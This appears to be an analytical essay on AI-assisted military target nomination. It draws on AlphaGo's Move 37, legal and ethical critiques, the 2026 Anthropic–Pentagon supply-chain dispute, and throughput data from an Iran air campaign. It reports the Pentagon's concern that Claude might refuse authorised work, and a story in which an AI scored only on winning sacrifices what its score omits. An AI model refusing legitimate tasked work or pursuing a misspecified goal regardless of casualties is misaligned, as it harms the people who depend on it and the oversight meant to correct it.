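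AlphaGo's training also ignored the margin of victory, counting every win as +1 and every loss as −1. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson imagines a choice between a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win and an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one. AlphaGo would choose the narrow win, which is worth 0.80 on average (0.90 minus 0.10), over the crushing one, which is worth 0.78. Human players like to win by a lot, and they also use a big lead as a rough guide to safety. Simpson suspects that some of AlphaGo's odd-looking moves come from cases where a bigger lead doesn't make winning more likely.

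### What the experts made of it

Move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. The white stone was on the fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played on the fifth. Players normally avoid this because it lets the opponent take a broad strip of territory along the side. One commentator called the move "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, who was judging the match, later said he was shocked at first. He said humans never play there because it's bad, but he could not say why it was bad. Announcers and many of the players in the room thought it was a mistake, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025).

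Fan Hui came to admire the move, saying that with it "all the stones played before worked together". Lee had thought AlphaGo was a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but Move 37 persuaded him that it was creative. Hassabis wrote ten years later that the move "proved to be decisive", because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

"Decisive" is probably too strong. Hassabis runs the company that built AlphaGo, and some observers thought the game stayed balanced long after the move. Players who have since analysed it with stronger programs tend to find that Move 37 was good, but that other moves were about as good and it hardly changed either side's chances. It was still a sound move that expert judges wanted to reject on sight, and the military argument depends only on that.

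AlphaGo also played other surprising moves. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, despite a Go proverb that this leads only to defeat, and gained a winning advantage. It also invaded corners early in the game, against long-standing textbook advice. Professionals began to try its ideas, and Kim Jiseok, one of South Korea's best players, won a tournament game using one of them.

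A later program, AlphaGo Zero, shows more clearly how far good play can differ from human habit. It started from random moves and trained on no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee, under the same match conditions. Silver, Schrittwieser and their colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played much worse.

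### How the Chinese military read the match

Chinese officers quickly saw a military lesson in the match. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes their reaction and was written shortly after AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, China's best player. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) had traditionally modernised by studying other countries' wars, but Kania found that a game had influenced its thinking on AI. Lee's defeat led to high-level seminars and symposiums, and PLA strategists called the match a "great war of man and machine".

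They took AlphaGo's success as a sign that AI could handle the complex analysis and planning that war requires, perhaps better than people could, and so could become integral to command decisions. Some also expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would move too fast for human minds and keeping a human in the loop would become a liability. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, believed AI would bring about a profound military revolution.

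The "singularity" is an extreme form of the argument from speed. Only the belief that a machine might plan better than a general depends on anything like Move 37. Kania was also describing what officers discussed in the year after the match, so her account is evidence of their interest but reveals little about what the PLA later built. She thought it was impossible to tell at that stage how the PLA's approach to human control would differ from the American one.

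Even so, one military's interest in AI-made plans can worry its rivals. Staffs prepare for an enemy by studying how its commanders have fought before, and this helps less if those commanders may soon act on plans no human made.

American officers had similar ideas. Paul Oh, an Army lieutenant colonel, wrote a short story for the Modern War Institute at West Point in which a colonel working for Project Maven hires AlphaGo's lead researcher to build "AlphaWar". The colonel wants to give the Army its own AlphaGo experience by having the program beat American officers in a wargame. AlphaWar makes decisions that nobody can explain, and the researcher eventually suspects this is because he optimised it for victory and not for limiting its own casualties. This problem follows directly from the way AlphaGo is scored. A program scored only on winning will sacrifice anything its designers left out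 of the score, which in war could include soldiers or civilians.

### Inhuman play as an asset

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case for wanting a machine that thinks differently from its users. In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) argues that AI's value may lie in how little it resembles the teammate or copilot that American defence projects often describe. He says the most successful militaries will be those that learn to use its "often alien forms of cognition". Most of his evidence comes from games.

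Libratus, a poker program, matters to his case because poker players, like commanders, cannot see everything the other side holds. It beat expert players with unusually small or large bets, sometimes twenty times the size of the pot. It also varied its bets more than any person could, which made it hard to read.

AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess without human games. It sacrifices pieces early, with no immediate gain, for an advantage much later. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched about 80,000 positions a second (Scharre has 60,000), compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional chess program it played against. AlphaZero therefore had to be far more selective about which positions to examine. Grandmasters have since explored new openings because of it.

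OpenAI Five was a team of five AI agents that played Dota 2, a computer game in which two teams fight over a map. The designers of OpenAI Five slowed the agents' reactions by 200 milliseconds to match a human's. The agents still attacked constantly and sent badly wounded characters into fights when human players would have held them back. Human teams tend to divide the map among themselves and stay in their own areas, but the agents kept switching areas. The final version won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 online games.

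Scharre draws his main inference from computer strategy games. Both sides have the same information, the same resources and units of the same speed, so a machine that wins must be using them better. In military terms, it is better at command and control. He accepts that the algorithms themselves would not transfer to real combat and that the programs often fail when the rules change slightly.

His examples mix two advantages, precision and unexpected strategy. OpenAI Five timed its blows more exactly than people can, and a program that won simulated dogfights used head-on gunshots that human pilots find almost impossible. Such precision is of little use to an analyst with a list of buildings. AlphaZero's sacrifices and Move 37 are more relevant to target nomination, because human players could always have made those moves but avoided them, thinking they were bad.

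### Unpredictable brilliance

Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance". In his account, Move 37 was brilliant because it put AlphaGo on the path to victory, and unpredictable because a human was very unlikely to choose it and the experts watching did not recognise its merit even after they had seen it. He thinks they would probably have refused to play it even if an AI had recommended it.

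Simpson expects the same from AI decision-support systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Some recommendations will match what the commander would have done anyway, or modestly improve on it. Others will look wasteful or dangerous, and he argues that the biggest advantage will probably come from these.

Simpson reasons that a recommendation the commander already agrees with saves time but doesn't change the plan. A suggestion she can see at once is better than her own idea helps, but her staff might have found it with another hour's work. When software predicts outcomes more accurately than people do, its advice should help most where human estimates are furthest off, and in those cases a human will think the advice is wrong. Enemy officers who learned similar rules of thumb are also least likely to have prepared for what it recommends. Simpson expects such decisions to exploit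 the enemy's mistakes and throw them off balance.

In one of his examples, the software recommends sending a main battle tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry on foot. Tanks are vulnerable in streets because soldiers can get close to them unseen. But the software may have calculated that there are almost certainly no enemy infantry nearby, and that a tank could cross the town fast enough to break up defences the enemy is still preparing near a crucial bridge on the far side. If the commander sees only the recommendation and not these estimates, it looks reckless. In another example, the software commits a large force to a place that it has identified as key terrain but the staff consider unimportant.

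Go also gives reason to think that war holds many undiscovered options. Go players had thousands of years of experience and millions of games to learn from, all with fixed rules and clear results, yet they still dismissed sound moves. Officers have far fewer wars to learn from, every war differs from the last, and historians may argue for decades about why one side won. Officers have therefore probably overlooked more good options than Go players did.

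Hassabis offers some evidence from outside games. DeepMind later used its AlphaFold system to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins. AlphaEvolve, its program for discovering algorithms, found a new way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which most AI depends, and Hassabis calls this the program's own Move 37 moment. Methods like AlphaGo's can therefore produce surprises in fields that are not contests, though in mathematics people can check the answer before they rely on it.

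The weak point in the argument from surprise is that brilliant advice may often look wrong, and a commander usually can't tell it from bad advice. Most of the advice that looks wrong may in fact be bad. AlphaGo could play Move 37 because its operators had agreed to place every stone it chose, at no risk to anyone, and the rest of the game showed whether the move was good. A commander has to decide which advice to trust, and Simpson thinks an AI's record in training can reduce this problem but not remove it.

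### What a Move 37 would mean for target nomination

Simpson writes mainly about where to send forces. The same idea can apply to choosing targets, as in the earlier example of a warehouse that supplies fuel to mobile missile launchers. All the cases below are hypothetical.

Software might nominate a kind of target that nobody had considered. Suppose a program searches a year of satellite images and finds that the fuel tankers keep stopping at a small inland workshop, and that whenever the workshop closes for a week, the number of launches drops two weeks later. The workshop may be the only place that can repair the tankers' pumps. No officer would have put it on a list, and one bomb there might do more than ten on the launchers' hiding places. But the pattern could also be a coincidence, and the workshop may mostly repair farm machinery. Analysts would know little about a target they had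 never thought to consider, and the board's military lawyer would want to know how it contributes to the fighting.

An unusual order of strikes would be easier to accept, since every target on the list could already have passed validation. The staff's list might put launchers first, the warehouse second and a minor bridge so far down that no aircraft are left to strike it. The software moves the bridge to the top because its simulations indicate that, without it, all the launchers will have to use a single road within two days, and a few aircraft can find them there. Fan Hui's remark about the earlier stones working together fits this sort of plan well, because a strike that achieves little by itself makes the later ones more effective. But the launchers can go on firing for those two days. Simpson points out that a surprising plan almost always moves risk from some soldiers to others, who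 may never know it.

The software might also advise against a strike. A full fuel warehouse may be a lawful target with aircraft ready to hit it, but a drone can follow each tanker that leaves it to a launcher. If the warehouse burns, the enemy will move his fuel somewhere that nobody is watching. Doctrine allows for such advice, since a validated target can go on the restricted list. The commander would give up visible damage now for a better chance of stopping the launches, much as AlphaGo gave up a wider margin for a better chance of winning. The software's designers would have to reward it for fewer launches to get this advice. If they reward it for the number of targets it finds or the force destroys, it will recommend hitting the warehouse.

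## The views of those who object and those who set conditions

Software may nominate the fuel warehouse or advise leaving it alone, depending on what its designers reward. Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, think such choices matter more as the software improves. Other critics base their objections on the law of war or the morality of killing, and some of these objections would stand even if the software never misidentified a target.

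### Cheap predictions and scarce judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which they match to the four stages of Boyd's OODA loop. They define prediction as using available information to fill in missing information. Recognising a tanker in a blurred picture therefore counts as prediction, even though the tanker is already there. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, and in war it includes setting objectives and rules of engagement.

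When a product gets cheaper, demand rises for the things used with it, just as people buy more butter when the price of bread falls. Similarly, machine learning has made prediction easier, so the good data and human judgement used with it become more valuable. Suppose a targeting board spends half an hour on each nomination. Ten nominations take five hours. If software raises the number to 300, the board needs 150 hours, or it has to give each one less thought.

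Sometimes a commander can make the judgment in advance, for example by ordering the staff to treat every launcher of a certain type in an empty desert as a priority. One decision then covers thousands of cases, and automation works well. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to a diagnosis that always leads to the same treatment. They think most military decisions are more like diabetes or depression, where the right treatment varies with the patient. In such cases each prediction needs a fresh decision, often by someone junior who knows the local situation.

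War is also short of reliable data. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best in logistics and administration, where data is plentiful and the goals are settled. They expect people to keep their advantage in strategy and command, where data is scarce and the goals are unsettled. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but involve difficult judgements, so people and machines should work together. When the goal is clear but the data is thin, a machine may efficiently attack the wrong thing, and they give targeting error as an example. Target nomination seems to belong partly with intelligence and planning and partly with this last case, because analysts have more video than they can watch but often know very little about who is inside a building.

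An intelligent enemy will try to make both shortages worse. For example, once software can recognise fuel tankers, the enemy can move fuel in milk lorries. The enemy can also corrupt the data, or use disinformation and moral controversy to divide the people who make the judgements. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, therefore expect wars with "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy" instead of quick robotic victories.

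Goldfarb and Lindsay's main historical evidence is that earlier machines shifted human work without removing it. Guided weapons, for instance, let smaller forces hit more precisely, but those forces needed more complex command. The XVIII Airborne Corps' 20-person cell seems to be a counterexample. They could reply that a practice range has known targets and an agreed aim, the conditions in which they expect automation to succeed. A more serious difficulty is that judgement can become more valuable without armies supplying more of it. A force may accept the extra nominations and give each one less thought.

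### What the law asks of a person

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, holds that the law binds people, so software may inform their decisions but must not replace them. It does not ask states to give up AI decision support. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), it accepted that faster analysis of more information could help people obey the law and protect civilians, but warned that relying too heavily on this analysis could lead to worse decisions.

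Three duties in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, apply directly to nominating targets. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse that held missile fuel on Monday may hold heating oil for a hospital by Friday. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A camera can show a man carrying a fuel can, but not whether the fuel is for a launcher or his own generator. If doubt remains, attackers must treat him as a civilian.

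**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people will be near the warehouse at each hour of the night, but it can't calculate how many lives destroying the fuel would justify, because the law sets no ratio between civilian deaths and military advantage. The advantage also depends on the commander's plan, and destroying the fuel matters much less if the enemy has already fired its last missile.

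**Precaution** requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose methods that limit civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. This duty continues after approval. If an officer accepts the nomination of a warehouse at six in the morning and a school bus parks beside it at nine, someone still has to notice the bus and reconsider the attack.

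The ICRC therefore wants people to keep control and judgement in decisions that put lives at risk, with enough time to deliberate. These people need to understand a system's limits and output well enough to reach their own view. That is hard when the system's best advice may look wrong, as with the obscure workshop in the earlier example.

Supporters of AI can fairly answer that tired analysts also make bad judgements, and that the "feasible" standard allows a quicker check when a launcher is about to fire. The argument about time is weaker for a fixed warehouse, because a force that runs short of time after nominating more buildings than its lawyers can consider has caused the shortage itself.

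### Producing targets as a routine

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, object to autonomous weapons for reasons that better accuracy would not resolve. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), they reject the idea that machines would make killing more humane by removing anger and fear. They draw on the history of systematic killing, in which organisations treated victims as items to be processed and divided the work so that few people felt responsible for the result. They argue that autonomous weapons encourage the same devaluation of the people attacked and erode the moral agency of the attackers.

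Renic and Schwarz wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but in a later essay for the law blog Opinio Juris they extended the argument to AI targeting with a human in the loop. A system that scores people must first reduce them to features it can count. If its owners judge it by how many targets it supplies, they have a reason to lower the threshold for labelling someone a target when the list runs short. The officer who reviews the list sees people the system has already labelled as targets. Approving them becomes routine, and hesitation that might have saved someone comes to look like a delay.

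In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, distinguishes how precisely a weapon hits a chosen point from whether the person or object there was a legitimate target. Greater precision does not make the target more likely to be legitimate. Her later article *Imaginaries of Omniscience* applies a similar criticism to the OODA loop. Suchman argues that much of the ambiguity of life on the ground is real, but that military planners treat it as noise from which better sensors can extract a clear signal. For example, a man may drive a tanker for the missile force in the morning and sell kerosene to villagers in the afternoon, and more images will not show whether he is "really" a military driver or a kerosene seller.

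Armies did what the critics object to before they had AI. They counted bodies in Vietnam and struck people from drones because their behaviour fitted a pattern, and human soldiers have committed massacres out of rage. So the critics need to show that software makes an old tendency worse. Their best argument is that one set of categories can now produce far more names than a room of analysts could. The criticism also applies much more strongly to software such as Lavender, which scores people, than to software that finds missile launchers. The definition used largely determines who counts as a "militant" but has little effect on what counts as a launcher.

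### Supporters who want better institutions

Other writers accept AI in targeting and blame most of the danger on the organisations that use it. CSET's analysts, the more optimistic, find that access to data is the main obstacle, but they base this on ammunition supply and air planning, not target nomination. They want the Pentagon to open up units' data and send teams to the combatant commands to support data work and evaluation. They would also put the new tools into command centres during real operations, so that engineers learn from actual use. A mistake made while learning this way might delay a delivery in ammunition supply, but in target nomination it could kill someone.

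Paul Scharre, who made the case for AI's "alien" thinking, sets a condition too. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, he told the Washington Post that AI lets the military prepare targets "at machine speed rather than human speed", but that people must check its output because it gets things wrong.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), written for the legal site Lawfare after a strike that apparently hit an Iranian school, the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was deeply flawed with or without AI. Software adds its own errors and can spread human ones faster, she says, and putting a human in the loop does not fix a badly designed process.

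Crootof points to safeguards the United States had already built. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it then hired about 166 people to carry it out. She says Hegseth's department scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. She cites experts who examined more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Easier missions might explain both trends, so this doesn't prove that protecting civilians caused the success, but it counts against the idea that doing so must make a force less effective.

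She proposes redesigning the process around the strengths and weaknesses of both people and machines, and using AI only where it is suitable. She also wants a way to compensate civilians accidentally harmed in attacks. War crimes generally require wilful conduct, so an honest but careless mistake may leave nobody liable. A duty to pay compensation would give the military a reason to learn from such mistakes even when there is no one to prosecute.

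### Anthropic's two refusals

Suppliers can also set conditions, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far they can do so. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traces the dispute to talks in autumn 2025 about a new military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

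In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), supported partially autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical, but wrote that today's systems were "simply not reliable enough". He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

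Neither refusal covers software that proposes targets to a person. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Days later, The Decoder relayed a Washington Post report that MSS, which included Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and ranked them by importance. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published on 5 March, Amodei repeated that the two exceptions were Anthropic's only concerns. He did not discuss target nomination by name, so readers can only infer from the limits he set that the company accepts it.

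Anthropic's position therefore relies heavily on the person who reviews the output. If Claude is too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone, some of its nominations will presumably also be wrong.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may lawfully do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and said such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people. The argument has some force in a democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

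It also has a practical side. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception, a call no commander wants to make during a missile attack. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, similarly argues that a vendor's control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

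The Pentagon had issued its supply-chain-risk label under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the California case, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed the company that "we are very close here" on a contract.

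On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that what matters under the law is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law was meant to address. The California ruling remained in force, but the Pentagon could continue removing Claude and barring contractors from using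 it in defence work.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it.

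Neither court had to decide whether AI should nominate targets. A supplier's contract is a weak way to settle that question, because the Pentagon can buy from a company with fewer conditions. Congress could bind every supplier. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers. Such reports might reveal how often these systems fail, but a duty to report would not by itself limit which targets the systems may nominate.

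### Where the camps differ

The table compares these views with those of the military advocates. Answers marked "implied" follow from a camp's argument, but its members have not given them directly.

| Camp | Does speed win? | Are the targets right? | Can people check? | Does surprise transfer to war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military advocates of AI targeting | Yes, especially if rivals are speeding up too | More often, because machines can search more of the data | Yes, a person makes the final decision | Some expect it to, and think the best advice may look wrong |
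| Goldfarb and Lindsay | Not reliably, because the enemy changes the problem | Only where the data is good | They must, and it will take more skill | Doubtful, because war lacks a game's clear goals and plentiful data (implied) |
| ICRC | Takes no position, but wants time for legal judgement | Software could help or mislead | Only if they have time and understand the output | Surprising targets still need a lawful basis (implied) |
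| Renic, Schwarz and Suchman | Speed weakens moral restraint | The system helps to define who counts as a target | Approval tends to become routine | Not addressed |
| CSET | Faster staff work is a real advantage | Depends on access to good data (implied) | Yes, with experienced users and support teams | Not addressed |
| Crootof | Not if mistakes waste the effort | Too often not, under the present process | Not reliably, without a better process | Not addressed |
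| Anthropic | Wants AI adopted urgently | Not reliably enough for AI to act alone | Relies on trained people to do so (implied) | Not addressed |

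## Does faster targeting win wars?

Suppose a staff spends 6 hours of a 24-hour cycle nominating targets, and software makes that step ten times as fast. The step shrinks to 36 minutes, but the other 18 hours stay the same, so the whole cycle takes 18.6 hours and is only 1.29 times as fast as before.

Computer designers call the rule behind this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If a step takes up a share p of the total time, and something makes that step s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

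1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is 0.25 and s is 10, so the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.775, or about 1.29. Even if nomination took no time, the force would be only 1.33 times as fast, because three quarters of the work would remain.

Nomination takes 24 hours of the 72-hour air planning cycle, so p is one third. Making nomination ten times as fast would make the whole cycle only 1.43 times as fast, and even instant nomination would leave 48 hours of other work. If the tenfold gain that one official credited to computer vision and the fivefold gain from language models both applied to this stage, the first would save 21.6 hours and the second less than two more. To plan a day's strikes within 24 hours, the staff would also have to do everything else more than twice as fast.

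The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that speeding up one doesn't affect the others. In practice, staffs overlap some phases, which changes the result slightly. A faster step can also slow down a later one, as in the earlier example of the board that has to consider 300 nominations instead of ten.

### Weapons, aircraft and targets worth hitting

Amdahl's law describes how long one target takes to pass through the process. Because staffs work on several days' plans at once, the number of targets a force can strike in a day depends instead on whichever resource runs out first.

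If a force approves 300 targets a day and has 250 bombs ready, but can fly only enough aircraft to strike 200, it will strike 200. If software raises the number of approved targets to 3,000, the force will still strike 200. The commander can choose the best 200 from a much longer list, which may be a benefit, but only if the ranking is good.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see the same problem in the Army's success with MSS. Artillery units that fire faster will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. At the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, the guns would fire 2,400 times a day if one decision in ten led to a shot. US forces used 13,629 strike munitions in the whole air campaign against Iran up to the April ceasefire, according to a figure from Admiral Cooper in JNS's *‘Operation Epic Fury’ costs estimated at $40 billion*. The guns would fire that many rounds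 in less than six days.

The Iran campaign, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury, used up some weapons much faster than others. Once US forces had suppressed Iran's air defences, aircraft could fly closer and drop guided bombs costing about $100,000 each in place of $2.6 million Tomahawk missiles. Long-range weapons were scarcer, and The Truth International, relaying CNN and an analysis by CSIS, reported that the campaign had used about 30 per cent of the Tomahawks and 45 per cent of the ground-launched Precision Strike Missiles. Munitions made up $22.3 billion of the $33.4 billion that the Pentagon had spent or lost by 29 June, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

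Officials disagree about how serious this is. Trump said in September that the country had more munitions than it could ever think of using. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* contrasts this with the inspector general's finding that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls". According to the watchdog group POGO's *The American Military's Center of Gravity*, the two positions are compatible because the United States had enough weapons for this war, but replacements have lead times of four to seven years. Software that saves a day of planning does not shorten those lead times.

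Faster targeting could also save interceptors, which cost much more than the Iranian missiles and drones they stop. Two analysts who briefed the advocacy group FDD Action argued that only sustained attacks on Iran's factories and stockpiles could overcome this disadvantage. On that view, finding a launcher quickly saves the interceptors its missiles would have used up. But the force still has to reach the launcher with an aircraft or missile. NDTV's *Report Claims US Lost 42 Aircraft During Operation Epic Fury Against Iran* cites a Congressional Research Service count of at least 42 US aircraft, including drones, lost or damaged.

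### A thousand targets in a day

According to CSIS, US forces struck 1,000 or more targets with the help of MSS in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. This is the war's best-known figure, and comparing it with later totals shows how the pace changed. The later totals come from US Central Command (CENTCOM), through Airforce Technology and the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and from a White House count cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). All the totals are rounded minimums, so the daily rates are rough.

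| End of period | Total targets struck | New targets per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours, from 28 February 2026 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First week | 3,000 | 330 |
| 12 March | 6,000 | 500 |
| 28 March | 11,000 | 310 |
| Ceasefire, 7 April | 13,000 | 200 |

By the end, the daily rate was about a fifth of the first day's. The software presumably hadn't become slower, so the drop had some other cause. The public figures don't show whether crews and aircraft needed rest, commanders were saving weapons, or the force was running out of targets worth bombing.

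The first day is also when quick nomination matters least, because staff with months to prepare can fill that day's target list by hand. US forces had been gathering near Iran since late December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran*, and analysts could have built target folders on factories and headquarters for months or years before that. Strikes in the third or fourth week, after Iran had moved whatever it could, would be a better test of what MSS adds.

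CSIS says the first day's total of 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before MSS, but gives no baseline. The claim implies the old limit was about 100 targets a day, which is hard to reconcile with earlier wars. The American plan for the first 24 hours of bombing in the 1991 Gulf War listed about 150 targets, not counting troops and many air-defence sites. In 2003 the Pentagon announced strikes on several hundred targets as the heavy bombing of Iraq began. The 1,000 total is roughly seven times the 1991 figure and only a few times the 2003 one.

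Even these ratios may make the 2026 campaign look more impressive than it was. US forces used 13,629 munitions on more than 13,000 targets, about one each, so a "target" in this count often seems to have meant a single aim point. In 1991, planners could list a whole airfield as one target and send a dozen aircraft against it.

CSIS's own evidence from the XVIII Airborne Corps also fits poorly with a tenfold rise in output. The corps used MSS to match the performance of the 2003 targeting cell with a hundredth of the staff. The 2003 cell had therefore already reached that level without MSS, though it needed a hundred times as many people. CSIS adds that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises, which could explain some further gain.

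The opening total is uncertain. FDD Action's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a summary of the briefing on 2 March, reports that American and Israeli forces together struck more than 1,000 targets in 48 hours. This figure and the opening total are both minimums, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the lower rate would cut CSIS's multiple by at least half.

Even if the tenfold figure were sound, it wouldn't isolate the effect of AI. The United States assembled two carrier strike groups, hundreds of fighter jets and more than 50,000 service members, and Israel was bombing at the same time. Weapons have also changed since 1991, when most of the bombs dropped were unguided and crews needed several to be confident of one hit. If one force has twice as many aircraft as another, and guided bombs let each aircraft hit five times as many targets per flight, it will strike ten times as many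 targets even if its staff work exactly as before. Measuring AI's contribution would require comparing the staff hours spent on each approved target, or the time from first sighting to strike, for the same kind of target with and without MSS.

### What the strikes achieved

On 8 April General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces had achieved their three military objectives. They were to destroy Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defence industry, so that Iran could no longer project power outside its borders. Long War Journal's *How to assess America’s 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) compares claims like this with the evidence available in April and concludes that the strikes severely degraded Iran's forces but did not destroy them, and that Iran could still attack ships near the Strait of Hormuz and fire missiles across the region.

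US officials said they had hit 450 missile storage sites and about 90 per cent of Iran's weapons factories. Iranian missile and drone attacks fell by more than 90 per cent in the first week, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Pentagonul afirmă că monitorizează situația în timp ce Iranul „își dezgroapă” rachetele*, which cites Business Insider. This drop is probably the best evidence for fast targeting, because a launcher hit on the first day can't fire on the second. But Iran may not have meant to keep up its massive opening salvos, and it may have held missiles back for a longer war.

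Much of Iran's arsenal survived. In April the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, The Washington Times (2026) reported. By November US intelligence estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Hindustan Times in *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*. Officials called the estimate uncertain, and a former CIA analyst of Iran's military said such figures can be "extremely low confidence" even with all the classified information.

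The same intelligence officials said Iran was making new missiles, though more slowly than before the war and largely from stored parts. NDTV's *Trump Claimed US 'Destroyed' Iran's Weapons. It Still Has 2,500 Missiles* cites a Western official's estimate of up to 50 new missiles a month. At that rate Iran would have made about 350 in the seven months after the ceasefire. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the missiles it had in November must have survived the bombing. Many were in underground bases. Strikes blocked the entrances to some of these bases, but satellite images later showed that Iran had cleared the rubble. Software can nominate a tunnel entrance in seconds, but the strike may block only the entrance and leave the missiles inside intact.

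Iran had recovered from earlier attacks as well. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* quotes a US intelligence assessment that Iran repaired its missile sites after Israeli strikes in 2024 and 2025 and looked to Russia and China for replacement equipment. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, said Iran had fully rebuilt its arsenal between the 12-day war of June 2025 and February 2026. According to Klare, US officials credit Maven's speed with preventing Iran from reconstituting its forces. Even if it did so from one day to the next, it did not stop Iran from rebuilding over several months.

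The political results are weaker still. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the ceasefire of 7 April led to a memorandum of understanding on 17 June, but that by the end of that month the talks had reached a stalemate and hostilities continued. On 4 December Iran's top security official said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until his country's seven conditions were met in full. British naval monitors recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump argued that the blockade made both a deal and new strikes unnecessary.

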